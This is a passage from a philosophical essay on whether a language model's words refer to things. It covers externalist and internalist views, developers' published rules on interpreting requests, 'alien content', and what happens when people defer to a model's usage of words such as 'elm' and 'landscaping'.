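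One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for the second step is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers, or *vector*, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This describes the start of the model's processing more accurately than the later stages. Mandelkern and Linzen report that researchers who examined BERT, an older language model, found that its vectors for an ambiguous word vary with the surrounding text and form separate clusters for the word's different senses. So a model's internal states can distinguish the two kinds of bat, though whether this amounts to an intention is a further question.

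They also point out that developers can train the same sort of system on images, proteins or brain scans, and that nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words. When somebody asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers places and trains, whereas a model calculates which pieces of text are likely to come next. The contrast is real, but it compares Sita's thoughts with the model's machinery, and a description of her brain cells wouldn't mention the subway either. A description of how the model predicts text therefore doesn't show that it has no information about Jackson Heights. To show that, one would have to show that nothing in the model keeps track of the place.

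Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that models can refer in a limited sense. He thinks the usual picture, in which each word hooks onto one thing, is misleading even for people. Nobody can inspect another person's mind for such a hook. We judge that someone is referring to Paris because they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept correction and keep to the subject. Human dealings with the world leave traces in language, and training turns them into stable numerical patterns that influence what a model produces. As indirect evidence, Rhee cites studies that found features inside models that seem to correspond to particular entities.

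Rhee claims only that models refer derivatively, because their reference depends on human practice. A model's internal features can't establish even derivative reference by themselves, since a model trained on Twin Earth would have the same feature for "water". But they fill a gap in the externalist account. The history of "Paris" connects the word with both cities, and something in the model has to determine which one a particular answer is about.

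### The internalist's complaint

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject both sides' framing of the question. In their view, only people refer, and they do so by using words when they have something to communicate. Luke's message and the ants' tracks have the same shapes, but a reader treats them differently because he supposes Luke was trying to tell him something.

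They add that externalists rely on a narrow range of examples. "Peano" can be traced back to a man and "water" to a liquid, but it is hard to say what "democracy" or "love" can be traced back to. Words such as "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and a language model doesn't occupy a place in a room or belong to a group of friends. These are fair limits on the externalist argument, which is stronger for an assistant's "elm" than for its "here".

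However, one of their examples counts against their view. They think we would obviously learn nothing about reference from a model trained only on photographs of ants' trails that accidentally spelled English sentences, however fluent it became. Externalists can agree, because nobody ever used those trails to refer to anything. But if we think a model trained on an encyclopedia is in a better position, the history of the training text must make some difference.

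Baggio and Murphy also explain why the question matters in practice. Suppose an AI writes a biography of Peano and gets some facts wrong. If "Peano" in its text refers to nobody, we can't strictly call the errors false, and the biography's accuracy depends on how each reader interprets it. To avoid this, they suggest that the characters a model plays in conversation might count as members of our linguistic community even if the model doesn't. We likewise want to take "electron" in an AI's summary of a physics paper as referring to electrons.

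### How the answer should be worded

This dispute matters for the assistant's reply, but it doesn't affect what the asker's own words refer to. A man who asks about the elm in his garden has asked about an elm, no matter who or what he asks. The assistant still has to decide how to read him, and it faces the same choice among the three readings as a pharmacist or greengrocer.

If the externalists are right, an assistant's reply in ordinary English has its ordinary public meaning. Whether "White gold is really gold" is true then depends on the usage on which the reference of "gold" depends. The assistant may still mislead a customer with a true sentence, as a jeweller might.

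If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the reply has only what they call *ersatz* meaning. Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote it and supply the meaning themselves. Suppose somebody asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot produces "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". The reader has good reason to take "bat" to mean the animal, because the sentence is then relevant and he learns something true. A developer who accepts this account can't defend a misleading reply by saying that it was true in the jewellery trade's sense. The reply had only the meaning the customer gave it, so the assistant should choose its words according to how that customer will understand them.

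The two policies usually lead to the same words, because people read an English answer as English. They lead to different words when the asker's understanding differs from public usage, as with Burge's patient, who may take a true correction to mean that nothing is wrong with his thigh. A reply that explains its own terms, like the pharmacist's, is suitable on either account.

If reference is secure for some words and doubtful for others, as Baggio and Murphy's examples suggest, an assistant can rely more on the secure ones. It can write "the elm in your photograph" instead of "the tree here", and "the boot of your car" instead of "the boot". These small changes help readers whichever theory is correct.

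### What developers ask for

Developers have published rules on how their assistants should interpret requests. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. When a request was unclear, they were usually supposed to give a helpful answer and state their assumptions, but to ask first if a wrong guess would cause serious problems. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally.

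These rules favour the asker mainly on what he wants, and leave open what his words refer to. The instruction to state assumptions is more useful for the second question, because it lets an assistant follow expert usage and tell the asker it has done so.

Anthropic's constitution also allows Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from context without endorsing it. If somebody asks what the Tower card means in tarot, Claude can reply that it stands for sudden upheaval. This is an expert-based reading of the question, with tarot readers as the experts. An asker-based reading may not supply an answer, because the asker may have no idea what the card means. A world-based reading can't supply one either, because the card has no underlying nature that could show tarot readers to be wrong about its meaning.

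The framework can't settle whether the card predicts anything. Answering within a framework can also be risky, as the miasma example shows. A believer in bad air who asks which streets have the worst miasma will act on the reply, perhaps by moving house while still drinking from the same well. Answering him in his own terms would confirm the belief that puts him in danger. An assistant can explain the Tower without comment when the asker only wants to know the custom, but if he is about to refuse an operation because of the card, it should tell him that the card has no bearing on the operation.

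When an asker's meaning is unclear, an assistant can also ask what he means, guess, or answer for several meanings at once. Asking someone to choose between two names is pointless if he can't tell them apart, as the greengrocer found. Answering for both meanings is best when it takes only one more sentence, as with the number of planets. Asking is safer for a question about mixing medicines, because a reader given several answers may stop at the first one that seems to fit.

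### Content that people have no words for

On the views discussed so far, the assistant's words have either human meanings or none. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever consider whether an AI system might mean something that people can't express. According to Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages*, they start from the claim that philosophers have explained what gives words their meanings by appealing to features that human communication just happens to have. They want a more abstract theory that could also apply to machines.

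For names, Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea of Gareth Evans, who held that a name refers to the main causal source of the information its user associates with it, even if much of that information is false. On their version, a system can refer to the main source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, then a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. The objection is a good one if only information from training counts. A defender could also count information in the conversation, where the main source is the bank's file on this customer. Koch already allows that a chatbot might pick up a name's reference from a user's message, though only for that chat.

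Cappelen and Dever also borrow Timothy Williamson's principle that the correct interpretation of a speaker is the one that credits the speaker with the most knowledge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model's output has no meaning of its own to discover, so they instead tell readers to choose the interpretation from which they will learn most. The two principles lead to the same interpretation of a sentence about bats and mammals, but they might lead to different ones if a system had discovered something its readers couldn't follow.

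Cappelen and Dever call this possibility *alien content*. In a mild case, an AI detects a disease that nobody has noticed, so there is no name for it. In a harder case, the cause it finds cuts across categories such as "disease" and "violence", and people would struggle even to say what sort of thing it was. Eklund sorts their examples into three kinds:

- Some are words for strange classes, like "grue". People might find them impossible to learn in practice, but grammatically they are ordinary predicates.
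- In others, the parts of a sentence would belong to categories that human languages lack, so they would be neither names nor predicates.
- In the strangest, the system's outputs wouldn't be true or false at all. They might, for example, express constraints on probabilities.

Eklund reserves "alien" for languages of the second and third kinds, which differ from ours in structure, but the first kind is the most likely to cause problems for an assistant. Suppose a medical AI has learned to group patients by a pattern in their blood tests that matches no known diagnosis, and that most of them have sore joints. If it reports that a patient has "arthritis" because that is the nearest English word, the patient's doctor will draw the wrong conclusions. It would do better to introduce a new name, describe the patients who have the pattern and explain what tends to happen to them. People could then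 use the name as Putnam used "elm", without being able to recognise the condition themselves.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that if GPT-3 means anything by its outputs, the stranger possibilities may apply even to it, though it was trained on human writing. But Koch's argument implies that if training passes on the reference of English words, "elm" in an assistant's reply refers to elms, however oddly the model represents them internally. Alien content would then be a problem about the model's internal representations, for which the vault's owner needed the map c. It would rarely affect what the English words in the model's answers mean.

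### When people defer to the model

People already ask assistants about words as well as things, like the judge who consulted ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping". If enough people accept a model's corrections, it may seem to have become one of the experts on whom Putnam's division of linguistic labour depends. But the model learned how to use words from people. If people defer to a model that follows their own usage, it is unclear what fixes the reference for anyone.

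This is Recanati's worry about deference that never ends, and the answer, as in the case of the three foresters, is that somebody has to examine the trees. As long as foresters do that and write about what they find, the circle of deference isn't closed, so it does no harm, and both the model's use of "elm" and the gardener's remain connected to elms.

Whether an assistant helps fix what a word refers to also depends on how people would react if an expert contradicted it. Suppose an assistant calls a hornbeam an elm, and a forester shows the gardener why it isn't one. If the gardener then drops the assistant's answer, he was treating the assistant as De Brabanter and Leclercq's student treated his teacher, as a convenient source of information about expert usage. Most people would probably react this way about trees. If so, the assistant doesn't help fix what "elm" refers to, however often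 they consult it.

The assistant's mistake could still spread if gardeners repeated it online and developers trained later models on those posts. At first this would be a widespread error that any forester could correct. If foresters eventually adopted the wider use too, "elm" would have changed its meaning, much as *yu* may have done when carvers extended it to jadeite. The first mistaken answer still wouldn't become true in retrospect. Even Jackman, who lets later usage help determine earlier reference, counts only changes that people make because they have learned something.

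Words such as "landscaping" are more exposed to a model's influence, because nobody can settle what they cover by examining a sample. Suppose a model tells a judge that installing a trampoline counts as landscaping, and the judge agrees. Insurers rewrite their policies to fit the ruling, lawyers write articles about it, and a later model learns from both. When another judge asks, the later model gives the same answer with better support, though part of that support comes from the first model's guess. A dictionary can influence usage in the same way, but readers can check which edition they are using and can often see dated quotations from other writers.

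To find out what people meant by "landscaping" when they signed a policy, a court would therefore need evidence from outside the model, such as landscapers' advertisements from before the ruling or a survey of their customers. The gardener's task is easier because he can check the assistant's answer against the tree.
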